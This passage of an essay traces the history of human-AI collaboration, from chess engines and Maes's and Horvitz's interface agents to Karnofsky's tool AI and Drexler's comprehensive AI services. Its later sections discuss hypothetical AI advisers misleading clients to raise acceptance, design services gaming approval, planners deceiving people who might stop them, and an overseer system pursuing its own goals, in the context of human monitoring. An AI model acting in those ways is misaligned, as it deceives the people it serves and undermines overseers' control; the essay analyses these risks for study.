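| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% | 69% |

More generally, combining people with an AI system usually gave better results than either alone when the people were better at the task, but worse results than the system alone when the system was better. Vaccaro and her colleagues suggested that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust a machine's advice. People who can barely recognize a fake review can't tell which of the machine's answers to overrule, so they overrule many correct ones. The losses from combining people and AI systems came mainly in tasks where people chose among given options. Combinations seemed to do better when people created something,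 such as a text, but only about a tenth of the results came from such tasks.

These experiments used AI systems that are now several years old, so they are a poor guide to how well today's systems perform. The pattern of results is more useful, because it implies that a person's help will do harm more often as machines overtake people at more tasks.

Later trials with doctors mostly fit this pattern. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult cases to diagnose. Those who could consult GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, scored a median of 76 percent, and those with only their usual references scored 74. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without it. In a 2025 trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, Goh and colleagues asked 92 doctors how they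 would treat patients, a question that often has no single right answer. Access to GPT-4 raised the doctors' scores by about 6.5 points, to roughly the level of GPT-4 alone.

All of these experiments needed a way to score the answers, so the researchers set the criteria beforehand. They also usually gave the person and the machine the same information. At Westinghouse, however, the production manager knew about the labor situation, information the computer lacked. Such knowledge can improve a plan even if the computer reasons better.

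### Chess with engines

Scott Morton used chess to explain the difference between supporting people and replacing them. In 1979 chess programs could beat poor players, but they troubled decent players only until those players found the program's weaknesses. He suggested a system that would instead help a player, in a different way at each stage of the game. In the opening, it would look up what grandmasters had played. In the ending, with two or three pieces left, it would calculate the best move. In the middle game, "where all the trouble arises", players could ask it for objections to a move they had in mind, or for several suggestions to choose from.

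In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's computer Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov, then the world's top-rated chess player, played six games against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain. Both men could consult a chess program, or *engine*, during play. The match ended 3–3, though Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 a month earlier in rapid games without computers. Kasparov said the engines had canceled his advantage in calculation. The result suggests that the same tool can help a weaker player more than a stronger one, although six games between two players are weak evidence.

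For some years, people with engines played better than engines alone. In 2005 the chess supercomputer Hydra beat Michael Adams, one of the world's best grandmasters, by 5½ to ½. That same year Arno Nickel, a German grandmaster of correspondence chess who had his own engines and many months to use them, won two games against Hydra and drew a third. Also in 2005, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament that allowed any kind of help, ahead of grandmasters who also had engines. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine could beat a strong player with a machine if the weak player had a better process. The amateurs' skill lay in deciding which positions to examine, for how long and with which engine, which Engelbart would have called executive capability.

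The advantage did not last. By 2006, engines on commercially available computers were beating the best unaided players in matches, and engines on mobile phones can now do the same. Teams that included people were still winning some of the open tournaments in 2014. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself, and it beat the leading engine of the time without losing any of their 100 games. By about the end of that decade, a person who overruled a top engine was much more likely to make the move worse than better. The date is uncertain because there were few such tournaments and the teams used computers of very different power. Correspondence players are still allowed to use engines, but at the highest level they now draw nearly all their games, which leaves a person hardly any room to affect the result.

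AlphaZero also shows how far the line between structured and unstructured decisions can move without the understanding that Gorry and Scott Morton thought was required. DeepMind's engineers gave the program the rules, including what counts as winning, and it could test itself against that criterion millions of times. Nobody turned a grandmaster's unspoken model of the middle game into a written procedure. A company deciding whether to close its northern branch has no such rule for what counts as success, and it can't test the decision by closing the branch repeatedly.

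## Software assistants that guess what the user wants

At Westinghouse the computer responded within seconds, but only after a manager had pointed at something on the screen. In the 1990s researchers began building programs that inferred people's goals from their behavior, so users would not have to state those goals or even ask for help. *Interface agents*, a review of the field, describes a shift from fixed, handmade descriptions of users to models that programs learned by observing users.

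Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT's Media Laboratory, thought that people could not go on directing computers one command at a time. The dominant style of computing was *direct manipulation*, in which people click and drag objects on a screen. Maes and Kozierok (1993), in *Learning Interface Agents*, complained that it required users to start every task and monitor every event, although more and more of them had no training. They wanted to give each user a program that, like a personal assistant, would learn the user's habits and gradually take over routine work. Maes called such programs agents. These agents predicted one small action at a time, such as where to file a message, and did not plan a series of steps toward a goal as today's AI agents do.

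### An email assistant with two thresholds

Programmers had already tried two ways of giving an assistant the knowledge it needs. Some let users write their own rules, such as rules for sorting mail. Users then had to notice that a rule would help, write it in a formal language and revise it when their habits changed. Others entered extensive knowledge about the software and its users in advance, which took enormous effort and produced a program that could not adapt to individual users.

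Maes and Kozierok's assistants learned by watching their users. This works only if a user's behavior is repetitive. It is most useful when different users repeat different things, since otherwise a programmer could write one set of rules for everybody.

The email assistant recorded each message together with what the user did with it. When a new message arrived, the program found the most similar earlier ones, giving more weight to features that had predicted the user's actions well, such as the sender. It then predicted an action and calculated a confidence level, which it compared with two thresholds:

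- Below the "tell-me" threshold, the assistant did nothing, though the user could ask to see its prediction.
- Between the "tell-me" and "do-it" thresholds, it suggested the action, and the user could accept or do something else.
- Above the "do-it" threshold, it performed the action without asking and listed it in a report that the user could read at any time.

Users set both thresholds separately for each kind of action, so they could demand more confidence for actions that are hard to reverse. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, a suggestion is close to level 5 and an automatic action is close to level 8, so the same assistant could work at different levels on two successive messages.

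Fleming and Cohen (1998), in *Interactive Interface Agents as Recommender Systems*, showed how such an assistant can get stuck. A user files messages from David Fleming in a folder called David and messages about the hockey pool in a folder called Hockey. Then David Fleming writes about the hockey pool. The four most similar earlier messages are these:

| Earlier message | Distance from the new one | Where the user filed it |
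|---|---|---|
| From David Fleming, about "Habs" | 0.8714 | David |
| From David Fleming, about "Hi" | 0.8892 | David |
| From Owen Barnhill, about "Hockey pool" | 0.9086 | Hockey |
| From S. Fillmore, about "Hockey pool" | 0.9090 | Hockey |

Each message adds 1 divided by its distance to the score of the folder the user chose, so closer matches count for more:

David: 1/0.8714 + 1/0.8892 ≈ 2.272

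Hockey: 1/0.9086 + 1/0.9090 ≈ 2.201

David scores highest, but by so little that the assistant's confidence is very low and it does nothing. The user could have settled the matter with one click. Fleming and Cohen therefore added a "bother threshold" for asking questions. Whether their assistant asks depends on how close the scores are, how important the actions are and how often it has interrupted the user recently. If it does not ask right away, it saves the question in a box in the corner of the screen until the user has time. Once it has an answer, it proposes a general rule, such as filing every message about the hockey pool under Hockey.

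Thresholds help only if the assistant is usually right when its confidence is high. Maes and Kozierok tested seven calendar assistants of the same design on several months' worth of meeting problems. The assistants learned to make mostly correct predictions, and their confidence was high for most of the correct ones and low for almost all of the wrong ones. But the users were simulated, and Maes and Kozierok expected real people's inconsistencies to slow the learning.

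Maes extended the approach to news, books and music in *Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload* (1994), which Brandeis University's *Agents* summarizes. She also let assistants get advice from one another, which helps an assistant that has few examples of its own.

### Shneiderman and Maes debate delegation

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, had coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982 and wanted users to keep control. He and Maes debated at two conferences in 1997, and *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts.

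Shneiderman thought people should be able to see their options, act in small reversible steps and see the result within a tenth of a second. He argued that people who understand and control a system in this way will take responsibility for what they do with it. One of his examples was a display that plotted the ages of 4,700 young offenders against the number of days officials took to decide on their treatment. Some of the points formed lines that his group at first took for a bug. The researchers clicked on these points and found that the authorities had brought the youths in on the same day, in the same county, on the same drug charge.

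Shneiderman doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate everything a person might notice in such a display. A program also cannot infer a goal that its users do not yet have, and the researchers wanted to explain the lines only after they saw them.

Maes replied that users no longer had enough attention to control everything themselves. The Web was too large and disorderly to display in full, most of its users were untrained, and people had more and more to keep track of. She argued that overloaded people delegate even tasks they could do themselves. She said she would not repair her own car, even if it had a perfect interface for fixing the engine.

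Maes's group had built programs that needed very different amounts of instruction. Letizia's user gave it no instructions. It watched which web pages the person read and looked ahead for linked pages on similar subjects. Kasbah, which bought and sold second-hand goods, needed a goal and criteria from its user, who might tell it to ask $12 for a U2 album, accept no less than $9, and hold out for a high price until near the end of two months. Maes's argument about overload supports both programs, but the danger of guessing the wrong goal applies mainly to Letizia.

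Maes conceded that agents complement direct manipulation but cannot replace it, since no program will predict every movie a person might want to see. Users must be able to understand and bypass an agent. She had also concentrated on tasks where mistakes do little harm, because she thought it would be very hard to build agents that are always right. She had told Wired in 1995, in an interview that Elon University excerpts, "We never will get 100 percent accuracy". She added that anyone who delegates a task, to a person or a program, gives up some accuracy.

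Shneiderman conceded "half a point", accepting that a program may adapt out of sight if users can still predict what their actions will do, just as a car may adjust its engine if the driver can still predict what the pedal will do. He also praised Firefly, an entertainment recommender from Maes's company, partly because its users made their choices by clicking in the ordinary way.

They still disagreed about responsibility. Shneiderman thought that calling software intelligent or autonomous encourages people to blame the computer for failures that programmers or operators cause. Maes agreed that people should take responsibility for their agents, but did not see why agents differed from other software in this respect. One difference is that people who click "delete" know what they have deleted, while someone whose assistant deletes a message automatically finds out only by reading the report.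 The user is responsible for setting the threshold, but had no chance to stop the mistaken deletion.

Maes had suggested that the autofocus on Shneiderman's camera was a kind of agent. Alan Wexelblat used the camera to photograph the second debate, and almost all of his pictures were unusable because he did not know that it focuses on whatever is in the center. Shneiderman blamed himself for giving poor instructions, Wexelblat as the user, and perhaps the manufacturer for a design that gave too little feedback.

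### Horvitz's rule for acting, asking or doing nothing

Maes left users to choose their own thresholds. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research showed how to calculate them. "Mixed-initiative" means that either the person or the program can start an action.

Horvitz's rule begins with *p*, the probability that the user has a certain goal, given what the program has observed. Each possible response also has a *utility*, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how good the outcome is for the user. It has one utility if the user has the goal and another if the user does not. The expected utility of a response is

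*p* × (utility if the goal is present) + (1 − *p*) × (utility if the goal is absent)

and the program chooses the response for which this is highest. The utilities in this example are illustrative:

| Response | Goal present | Goal absent | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 | *p* |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 + 0.1*p* |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1 | 1 − 0.6*p* |

Acting is ideal if the user wants the service and worst if the user does not. Asking takes some time either way but avoids the worst outcome. If *p* is the probability that the user wants the service, doing nothing and asking are equally good when 1 − 0.6*p* = 0.7 + 0.1*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 0.43. Asking and acting are equally good when 0.7 + 0.1*p* = *p*, which gives *p* ≈ 0.78. The assistant therefore does nothing below 0.43, asks between 0.43 and 0.78, and acts above 0.78. If it could not ask, it would switch from doing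 nothing to acting at 0.625.

The thresholds depend on the situation. If the user is in a hurry, missing a chance to help does more harm. If the utility of doing nothing when the goal is present drops from 0.4 to 0.2, the assistant starts asking once the probability of the goal reaches 0.33.

Suppose the user is concentrating on something else, so that a needless question is worth only 0.5 instead of 0.7. The assistant then stays silent up to a probability of 0.56, but it also starts acting without permission at 0.71 instead of 0.78, because asking has become less attractive relative to both silence and acting. A designer who considers only the annoyance of questions will get a program that acts without permission more often. Horvitz pointed out that unwanted actions also do more harm when a person is concentrating, which raises the threshold for acting again.

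The rule does not supply the utilities, so someone still has to judge how bad a needless interruption is compared with a missed chance to help. Horvitz noted that people who set thresholds directly make this judgment implicitly. Users of Maes's email assistant did so when they set its thresholds.

### LookOut

Horvitz tried the rule in LookOut, a program that helped people schedule meetings from their email in Microsoft Outlook. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated from the text how likely the user was to want the calendar or an appointment. Its developers had trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar, and it could keep learning from the user's actions.

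If the probability was high enough, LookOut searched the message for a date and time. It could interpret "tomorrow" in a message from yesterday as today. It then opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to correct and save. If it could not identify a day and time, it displayed the most relevant week or month. Even a wrong guess usually left the user near the right place in the calendar.

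The timing of an offer matters too. Horvitz recorded how long people spent on a message before they scheduled anything. He found that they wanted more time with longer messages, up to a point, so LookOut timed its offers to match. In one mode, an animated character asked its questions aloud, and users could answer "sure" or "go away". If they ignored the question, the character made an apologetic gesture and disappeared.

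Horvitz described LookOut's design in detail but reported no test of whether it saved people time. His method has still been influential, and in a university lecture Mutlu calls it "the foundational framework for proactive intelligent systems".

### The Office Assistant

Far more people encountered the Office Assistant, an animated character that Microsoft included in Office 97. Its most familiar form was a paper clip called Clippit, or Clippy, which appeared with tips. Clippy became the standard example of an annoying assistant, but it differed greatly from the system that Microsoft's researchers had designed.

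Horvitz, Jack Breese and colleagues described that system in *The Lumière Project* (1998). Their prototype for the spreadsheet program Excel looked for signs of trouble, such as searching through several menus, pausing after a burst of activity or undoing a step. From these it calculated what the user probably needed and how likely the user was to want help at that moment. If that likelihood passed a threshold, which users could adjust with a slider, the prototype displayed a small window. The window disappeared with a brief apology if the user ignored it.

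| | Lumière prototype for Excel | Office Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Goals or problems covered | About 40 | Up to thousands in each Office program |
| Record of the user's skills | Kept from one session to the next | None |
| Evidence | Patterns of actions over time, combined with the words of any question | A few recent actions, or the words of a question |
| When help appeared unasked | When the user probably wanted it | When a simple rule applied |

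Horvitz wrote in *Lumiere Project*, an account of the research, that the Office team had added the simple rules to bring up tips. When the researchers heard of the plan, they had worried that this would distract people.

The Assistant's best-known line was "It looks like you're writing a letter", followed by an offer of help. An assistant that uses a fixed rule for detecting letters will make the same offer for the fiftieth letter as for the first. Many users disliked the character. Microsoft turned it off by default in Office XP in 2001 and removed it from Office 2007.

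The Office Assistant's reception is evidence against fixed rules and perhaps against animated characters. It is little evidence about Horvitz's method of deciding when to interrupt, because the Office Assistant did not use that method. Microsoft never tried the full prototype on the general public, so it is unknown whether the method would have succeeded. An assistant that covers thousands of goals but sees only a few recent clicks would seldom have good reason to be confident, so a careful version might have stayed silent most of the time.

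In the 1997 debate, Shneiderman had said that humanlike characters were not the future of computing, citing Bob, an earlier Microsoft product that had failed. Clippy's reception supported his view. He was just as skeptical about addressing computers in ordinary language, but he turned out to be wrong about that.

### Goals that nobody states

In Maes's and Horvitz's designs, the goal is still the user's, but the user doesn't have to state it. The program needs the user because it lacks information about what the user wants, and it tries to get this information by observing the user instead of taking instructions. Drexler later proposed a similar approach for larger decisions, using models that predict what people would approve.

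These designs also take into account the demands they make on the user's attention. Licklider had wanted to avoid wasting computer time, but by 1999 Horvitz was calculating whether asking the user a question would be useful enough to justify the time it took them.

Observing users works best for learning their habits. An assistant could learn from a sales manager's past reports that the manager wants them organized by region and delivered before Thursday. It could not learn from those reports that the board is now thinking of closing the northern branch. Designers also decide in advance which goals a program can recognize. LookOut considered only whether the user wanted to schedule something or see the calendar, so it could not recognize any other purpose.

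Before building its models, the Lumière team ran an experiment in which Excel experts sat in a separate room, watched users' screens and typed advice. The users knew only that an experimental help system was tracking their work. The experts could work out what people were trying to do, but often with difficulty. Wrong advice caused another problem, because users tended to take it seriously and try the features it mentioned. The experts took this as confirmation that their advice was right, so they gave more of it and led the users further astray.

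A program that learns from people's reactions could make the same mistake, because its advice changes the behavior it uses to infer their goals. The experts improved with practice by offering advice more cautiously, breaking it into small steps, and beginning it with phrases such as "if you are trying to do x", which left users to decide whether x was their goal.

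## Drexler's comprehensive AI services, 2019

The experts in the Lumière experiment could only give advice, and their users decided whether to act on it. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky proposed the same restriction for AI systems far more intelligent than people. He was co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell and was assessing the institute, a charity that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. Its staff expected such a system to be an agent that reshapes the world to score as highly as possible on some measure, so they wanted to find a measure consistent with human values. Karnofsky put the chance of disaster from such an agent above 90 percent, even if a hundred outstanding experts had checked the design. He thought the institute had neglected a safer kind of system, which he called a tool.

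### Recommending without acting

Tools and agents both first calculate which action would score highest on some measure, given the data they have. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool only displays it, along with its likely effects and the alternatives. Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one. The driver can change the settings, take another route or stay at home. This arrangement is level 3 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

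*Tools versus agents* illustrates the difference with a system asked to prevent human suffering. The system finds two plans: kill everyone, or cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. An agent might carry out the first plan, but a person who saw both on a list could reject it.

One objection was that a tool may need more data to score its options, and that collecting data is already an action. Karnofsky replied that a tool can recommend what to collect, and that people could stop reviewing each proposal once they had seen a particular kind of data collection work as intended. He also expected tools to help people work out how to build a safe agent, so he didn't rule out agents forever.

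Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools would lose to agents. His economic argument is that people want results, as a driver wants to arrive and settles for directions only as a substitute. The person who acts on a tool's advice also becomes the slowest part of the process as the tool improves. Suppose a decision takes 100 seconds, 90 for the machine and 10 for the person who checks it. Removing the person saves a tenth of the time. If the machine becomes a hundred times as fast, the decision takes 10.9 seconds, 10 of them for the person, and removing the person makes the process about twelve times as fast. The same arithmetic put an upper limit of about 6.7 on the speedup from Licklider's partnership.

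Branwen also argued that agents will be more intelligent than tools. A program that learns to recognize animals from 99 photographs of dogs and one of a cat may label everything a dog. If it can choose its own examples, it will select more photographs of cats. DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human Go games, which is a tool's task. It became better than any human only after it played against itself and could try moves that nobody had recorded. An agent can always limit itself to giving advice, so with enough data to learn when acting is useful, it should do at least as well as a tool.

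This last argument covers only what the two kinds of system can achieve, not what happens when they are wrong. But Branwen's point about speed doesn't depend on any assumption about intelligence, and he also showed that Karnofsky's example is less harmless than it looks. Because so many drivers follow the routes on their phones, the advice itself changes the traffic, sometimes for the worse.

Karnofsky had considered that programmers might race to build agents in order to gain power. He answered that people that reckless would also ignore any theory of safe agents, so security measures would be needed to stop them. His answer doesn't cover the ordinary customers and companies Branwen had in mind, who would choose agents because they are faster and more convenient.

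### Services that may act

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler allowed AI systems to act but limited each one's purpose. Drexler worked at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and was known for his earlier work on nanotechnology. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who discussed the report with him, noted a parallel between the two subjects in his response, *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). Drexler had promoted precise manufacturing over self-replicating machines in nanotechnology, and in AI he similarly preferred a large collection of useful products to a single self-improving system.

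An AI service performs a bounded task, such as driving a car or operating a robot, with limited resources and in a limited time. Drexler's main example was translation. A superb translator might need extensive knowledge of history, psychology and engineering, but its task is still to turn one text into another, and the task ends when the translation is done. A system can therefore have broad knowledge without having broad goals.

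Drexler argued against the alternative, a single system with general abilities that pursues its own goals in the world and keeps rewriting itself. He called this an AGI agent, after "artificial general intelligence", and it is called a *general agent* here. Most of the AI agents that people now use are closer to services, since they accept a project, complete it and stop. Drexler expected services to include stable agents with bounded tasks.

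No finite list of services covers everything people might want, so Drexler included the service of developing new ones. Suppose a sales manager wants a weekly forecast of which customers are about to leave, and no existing service provides it. A development service would interpret the request, ask about anything unclear, suggest approaches, build and test a forecasting system, monitor its performance, and improve it in response to complaints. Together, the services could then take on any task, though no single service could. This is why Drexler called them "comprehensive", meaning it as the counterpart of "general" in artificial general intelligence.

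Developing AI is also a task, so services could gradually take over AI research and speed it up. In Drexler's version of this process, some systems build others, and none has to modify itself. People had usually imagined one machine that redesigns itself and quickly surpasses everyone else.

### Why a general agent would add little

Drexler began with the services customers pay for, such as driving a car, designing a spacecraft, caring for a patient or proving a theorem. None of these jobs needs every ability, and a development service can supply a missing ability. He therefore saw no strong practical reason to put all the abilities into one system and give it goals of its own.

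Drexler also thought that a general agent only seems simpler than a collection of services. To improve itself, it would have to do everything a research laboratory does, including designing, testing and correcting new versions. A diagram with one box labeled "agent" hides this work but doesn't reduce it. He believed such an agent would also require conceptual breakthroughs, while services could develop step by step from existing practice.

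Separate services are also easier to oversee. Engineers can test a component before they install it, limit what information it receives, and keep using a version that works. They can get competing proposals from several independent systems and use others to look for faults in those proposals. A single system is harder to check this way because its parts are hidden and it may have a reason to mislead its testers.

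These arguments show that companies could do without general agents, not that nobody will build them. Drexler thought people probably would unless someone prevented it, since so many researchers dreamed of doing so and advanced services would make it easier. He hoped people would by then have powerful services to help them keep such agents under control. He also admitted that "there is no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents.

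### One request for a footbridge

Engineering design was Drexler's test case, because a system that designs things has to understand the world, make plans and talk to people, and all three had worried writers on AI risk. He described an architecture in which different services handle different parts of the job. If a town asked for a footbridge from a school to a sports field, the work might go like this:

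| Stage | What the services do | What people say |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Turn speech, sketches and references to earlier bridges into an outline | The town's engineer describes the bridge and where it should go |
| Specification | Turn the outline into exact requirements, such as span, load and budget, and ask about gaps | The engineer answers: wheelchairs must be able to cross, and the road can close for only one night |
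| Search | Generate designs, simulate each one, score it against the requirements, and try again | Nothing |
| Library | Reuse parts of earlier designs and store new ones | Nothing |
| Proposal | Explain several designs, with their costs, benefits and risks | The engineer chooses one or changes the requirements, which starts another search |
| Screening and use | Compare the design with competing ones, look for ways it could fail, and monitor the finished bridge | Regulators approve or refuse it, and users complain or don't |

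Engelbart's architect gave an instruction for every change on the screen, while the town's engineer speaks only before and after the search, in which the system may examine thousands of designs. The architect also had to think to ask whether the windows would dazzle drivers. Drexler wanted design services to include models of what people care about, so that the system would check for glare without being asked.

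Drexler saw the engineer's answers as part of the design work rather than a delay, because designing something for people includes finding out what they want. He thought a company would lose value by leaving people out. His argument is convincing for the specification and the proposal. The search depends on how well the requirements express what the town wants, and if they omit something, the services may reject the best bridge before anyone sees it.

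Drexler argued that this architecture avoids the usual dangers because each component has a narrow job, and none is assigned to improve itself or to steer the world toward some future state. Developers would also select components for efficiency, so they would reject a component that spent resources on anything but its job. But this selection removes only behavior that lowers a component's score. If a design service learned that engineers approve attractive drawings more readily than sound ones, it would score higher by producing attractive ones. Drexler acknowledged this problem and compared it to foods that stimulate the appetite whether or not they are healthy.

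### Participation, guidance and monitoring

If a person slows down a fast process, competitors who remove that person will get ahead. Writers on AI risk feared that this would happen in AI research itself, where it might matter most. Drexler replied that human involvement takes three forms, and that only one of them has to slow the work down:

- *Participation* means acting inside the process, for example by choosing or approving each experiment.
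- *Guidance* means setting objectives for the research and assessing its results.
- *Monitoring* means observing the research, including its flows of information, its use of resources and the abilities of what it produces, in order to intervene if something looks dangerous.

Suppose an automated laboratory tests a new training method every hour. If a person must approve each test and takes an hour each time, the laboratory runs at half speed. If the person instead reads the results every Friday and sets objectives for the following week, testing never has to pause. A company could therefore give up human participation to gain speed, while keeping human guidance and monitoring.

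The argument depends on a distinction between basic research and applications. Basic research produces algorithms, training methods and tools, which Drexler thought need not affect the outside world directly. He exempted applications, which do affect it, and expected many of them to need repeated rounds of development with extensive human involvement. His claim that people need not slow progress therefore covers improvements to the technology, but not a service that prescribes drugs or runs a company's warehouses.

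Even in basic research, working without delay carries a risk. The laboratory runs 168 tests from one Friday to the next, and if the week's objective was wrong, most of them may be worthless. Wiener had worried about the same gap between a fast machine's actions and people's understanding of them. Monitoring can also slow the work when someone notices something alarming. They have to stop the laboratory or let it continue while they investigate, and operators facing competition will want it to continue. Drexler left open what the monitors should look for, expecting later experience to settle it.

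Drexler thought the process itself would still need people. In 2019, automated methods could search for better designs only within limits that researchers had set. He expected setting new limits and making fundamental innovations to depend on human insight "for some time to come", but gave no date.

### Asking people less often

Applications need a lot of guidance, so Drexler looked for ways to get more use out of each thing a person says. He adopted the computer scientist Stuart Russell's suggestion that AI systems could learn what people approve of by reading, since so much writing describes what people do and what others think of it. News, novels, advice columns and court records would provide examples. Volunteers could then try to fool the system with difficult cases, and developers would train it on its mistakes.

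The resulting model would predict whether people would approve of an action and its consequences, but it would not predict the consequences. It could flag a plan to save water by shutting off a hospital's supply, but not a plan that would shut off the supply through a fault nobody had foreseen. Drexler therefore thought the model would be most useful against plans whose intended effects were misguided.

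Such a model also helps a system decide when to ask. Drexler expected it to be easier to predict whether people would care about something than whether they would approve. The system should consult people when they would probably care but their preference is unclear, and it can go ahead when they are unlikely to care. Horvitz's assistant similarly weighed the value of an answer against the disruption of asking.

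If 10,000 people using the same service would each have corrected the same mistake, one person's correction can also spare the other 9,999 the trouble. Systems can also learn people's goals and methods by watching them work. Other AI systems can criticize plans and point out problems, so that people examine only the doubtful plans.

All of these methods work better for what people have in common than for what one person privately wants. With a model of approval, the sales manager's reporting service could predict that boards dislike misleading charts, but not that this board may close the northern branch. Drexler thought the criteria for approval might be fairly simple for self-driving cars but impossible to settle for tasks with broad effects on human affairs.

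### Who chooses the strategy

Drexler accepted that people will hand over decisions in which speed is critical, such as those in missile defense and trading, where a system that waits for a person will lose. But he thought competition would give leaders little reason to hand over strategic decisions, where the stakes are higher, there is more time, and the criteria are often unclear.

Drexler argued that a system able to make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and that a leader who chooses among them gets most of the benefit and keeps control. The choice need not cause delays, because an organization can follow its old strategy while its leaders consider a new one. A strategy can also provide for fast action. American nuclear strategy, for example, took decades of planning and revision, but it includes responses that would begin almost immediately. In an emergency, a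 leader could glance at a list of good options and pick one by instinct.

In this arrangement, the AI system uses a great deal of judgment to find the options and estimate what each would cost, achieve and risk. The leader sets the purposes by deciding how much each of those things matters, which forecasts can't determine.

The leader's choice means little if the adviser has rigged the options. Drexler thought that developers could avoid this by changing what they reward. Let *p* be the probability that a client follows a piece of advice, *V* the value of the result if the client does, and *V*₀ the value if the client does not. If developers train an adviser to produce good results in the world, they reward it for

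*p* × *V* + (1 − *p*) × *V*₀

and it can raise this total by making *p* larger, for example by exaggerating the merits of its plan. If they instead reward it for *V* alone, it gains nothing from persuasion.

Suppose ignoring the advice is worth 0, plan A is worth 10 but has only a 50 percent chance of acceptance, and plan B is worth 8 and has a 90 percent chance. Under the first reward, B scores 7.2 and A scores 5, so the adviser proposes the weaker plan. It could score even higher by misleading the client into accepting A. Under the second reward, it proposes A. The method requires someone to estimate how well a plan would work if the client followed it, which is difficult for plans that nobody has tried. Drexler also warned that competing companies might sell advice that pleases clients but harms them, because clients often choose the advice they like best.

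Ngo doubted that human leaders would stay in charge, because a company would have no reason to employ a chief executive who could not improve on the strategy one AI system proposes or on the way another carries it out. The company's separate systems might then merge into one that makes the decisions itself, perhaps with an instruction as open-ended as "maximise shareholder value". Ngo reported that Drexler agreed this scenario was dangerous and thought it more relevant than others.

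The experiments that Vaccaro and her colleagues pooled support Ngo's concern, because the losses came mainly when people chose among given options, as Drexler's leaders would. But the criteria in those experiments were fixed. A leader who chooses between saving money and keeping people employed is partly setting the criterion, and a better forecaster cannot show that the choice was wrong. Drexler expected senior decision-makers to keep this role by refusing to hand it over, unless someone more powerful removed them. But a company's owners are more powerful than its chief executive, and they may care only about the share price.

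### Curing cancer without defining human welfare

Nate Soares, a researcher at the charity Karnofsky had assessed, described a superintelligent system told to cure cancer without harming the patient. Those instructions would not stop it from stealing resources, covering the planet with laboratories or kidnapping people for experiments. To rule out every such plan in advance, its designers seem to need a complete account of what is good for people.

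Drexler answered that nobody would organize medical research this way. Developing a single treatment involves inventing techniques, running experiments, modeling how the body works, comparing proposals and allocating money. Different AI systems could do each of these jobs, and none would have "cure cancer" as its task. A system that models proteins learns its task from examples and developers' tests. It doesn't need a theory of human welfare, just as a translation system doesn't need a formal definition of translation.

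People already supervise the parts of medical research that can hurt someone. Patients and physicians decide on treatment, regulators decide on trials, and legislatures make the rules. The law requires much of this supervision, so a system that skipped it would not have completed its task. AI services could make supervision easier by describing a proposal's likely effects on people and pointing out what those people would probably object to.

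Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, summarized the report in a January 2019 post, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*. In the comments, Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk, asked what would happen if someone requested a plan for curing cancer from a planning service. Dai saw no reason why the plan could not cause human extinction or include deceiving anyone who might stop it, even though the service's task would be bounded, ending once the plan was finished.

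Shah conceded that the danger then lies in the plan. He thought it would be easier to deal with there, because people can read a plan before anyone carries it out and can ask for one that follows the spirit of a request. He said he couldn't fully explain why this felt easier. Another commenter, Peter McCluskey, thought Drexler would consider "cure cancer" too broad a goal for software and would want people to break it into smaller tasks.

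In that case people must not only set a goal but also divide the problem, assign the parts and notice when the parts don't fit together, which is close to what Engelbart called executive capability. Drexler expected AI systems to take over much of project management. If they take over this work too, one of them may need to understand the whole problem. Dividing the research removes the need to define human welfare only as long as people keep judging how the parts affect patients and everyone else.

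### One system or many

Much of the disagreement over Drexler's forecast was about whether separate services could compete with a single integrated system. Shah expected services to arrive first because they need less computing power. But in computer vision and language processing, systems that learned a whole task at once had outperformed systems that people had divided into parts. He expected integrated systems to overtake services in the same way, one task after another, as computing power and data grew.

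Ngo used his own essay on Drexler as an example. To write it, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise that impression as he went. He did not see how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote the essay. People use the same mental abilities for most of what they do. If different services needed the same abilities, it would be more efficient to build those abilities into one system that could learn new tasks quickly.

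Ngo also saw a dilemma. Powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a single system. Combining them for unfamiliar tasks would need an overseer with broad knowledge and long plans, and if that overseer pursued a goal of its own, it could use the other services to achieve it. Ngo guessed that Drexler would build the overseer from bounded services too. The question would then be how much performance would be lost by dividing the overseer in this way.

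In emails that Shah published with his permission, Drexler rejected the intuition that a single agent would be more flexible or efficient, attributing that intuition to "an illusion of simplicity" that comes from hiding the mechanism in a box. He also argued that training a system hard for a bounded task restricts its behavior, however much knowledge the task requires. Shah agreed that this might keep even integrated systems from searching for long-term plans, so the two differed more about how AI systems would be built than about what those systems would try to do. Drexler's reply does not address Ngo's dilemma, because a system trained for a bounded task may still be powerful enough to be dangerous.

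Dai raised a more practical difficulty, that it might take little to turn services into an agent. Someone could connect a service that makes plans to one that carries them out, and connect both to the internet. Shah answered that Drexler would not call the result a general agent, since its goal would depend on what people asked for and they could still inspect its plans. Being able to inspect the plans is an advantage if people do it, but the person who assembled the system might have wanted to avoid the delay of inspection. Dai's combination resembles the AI agents that companies later sold.

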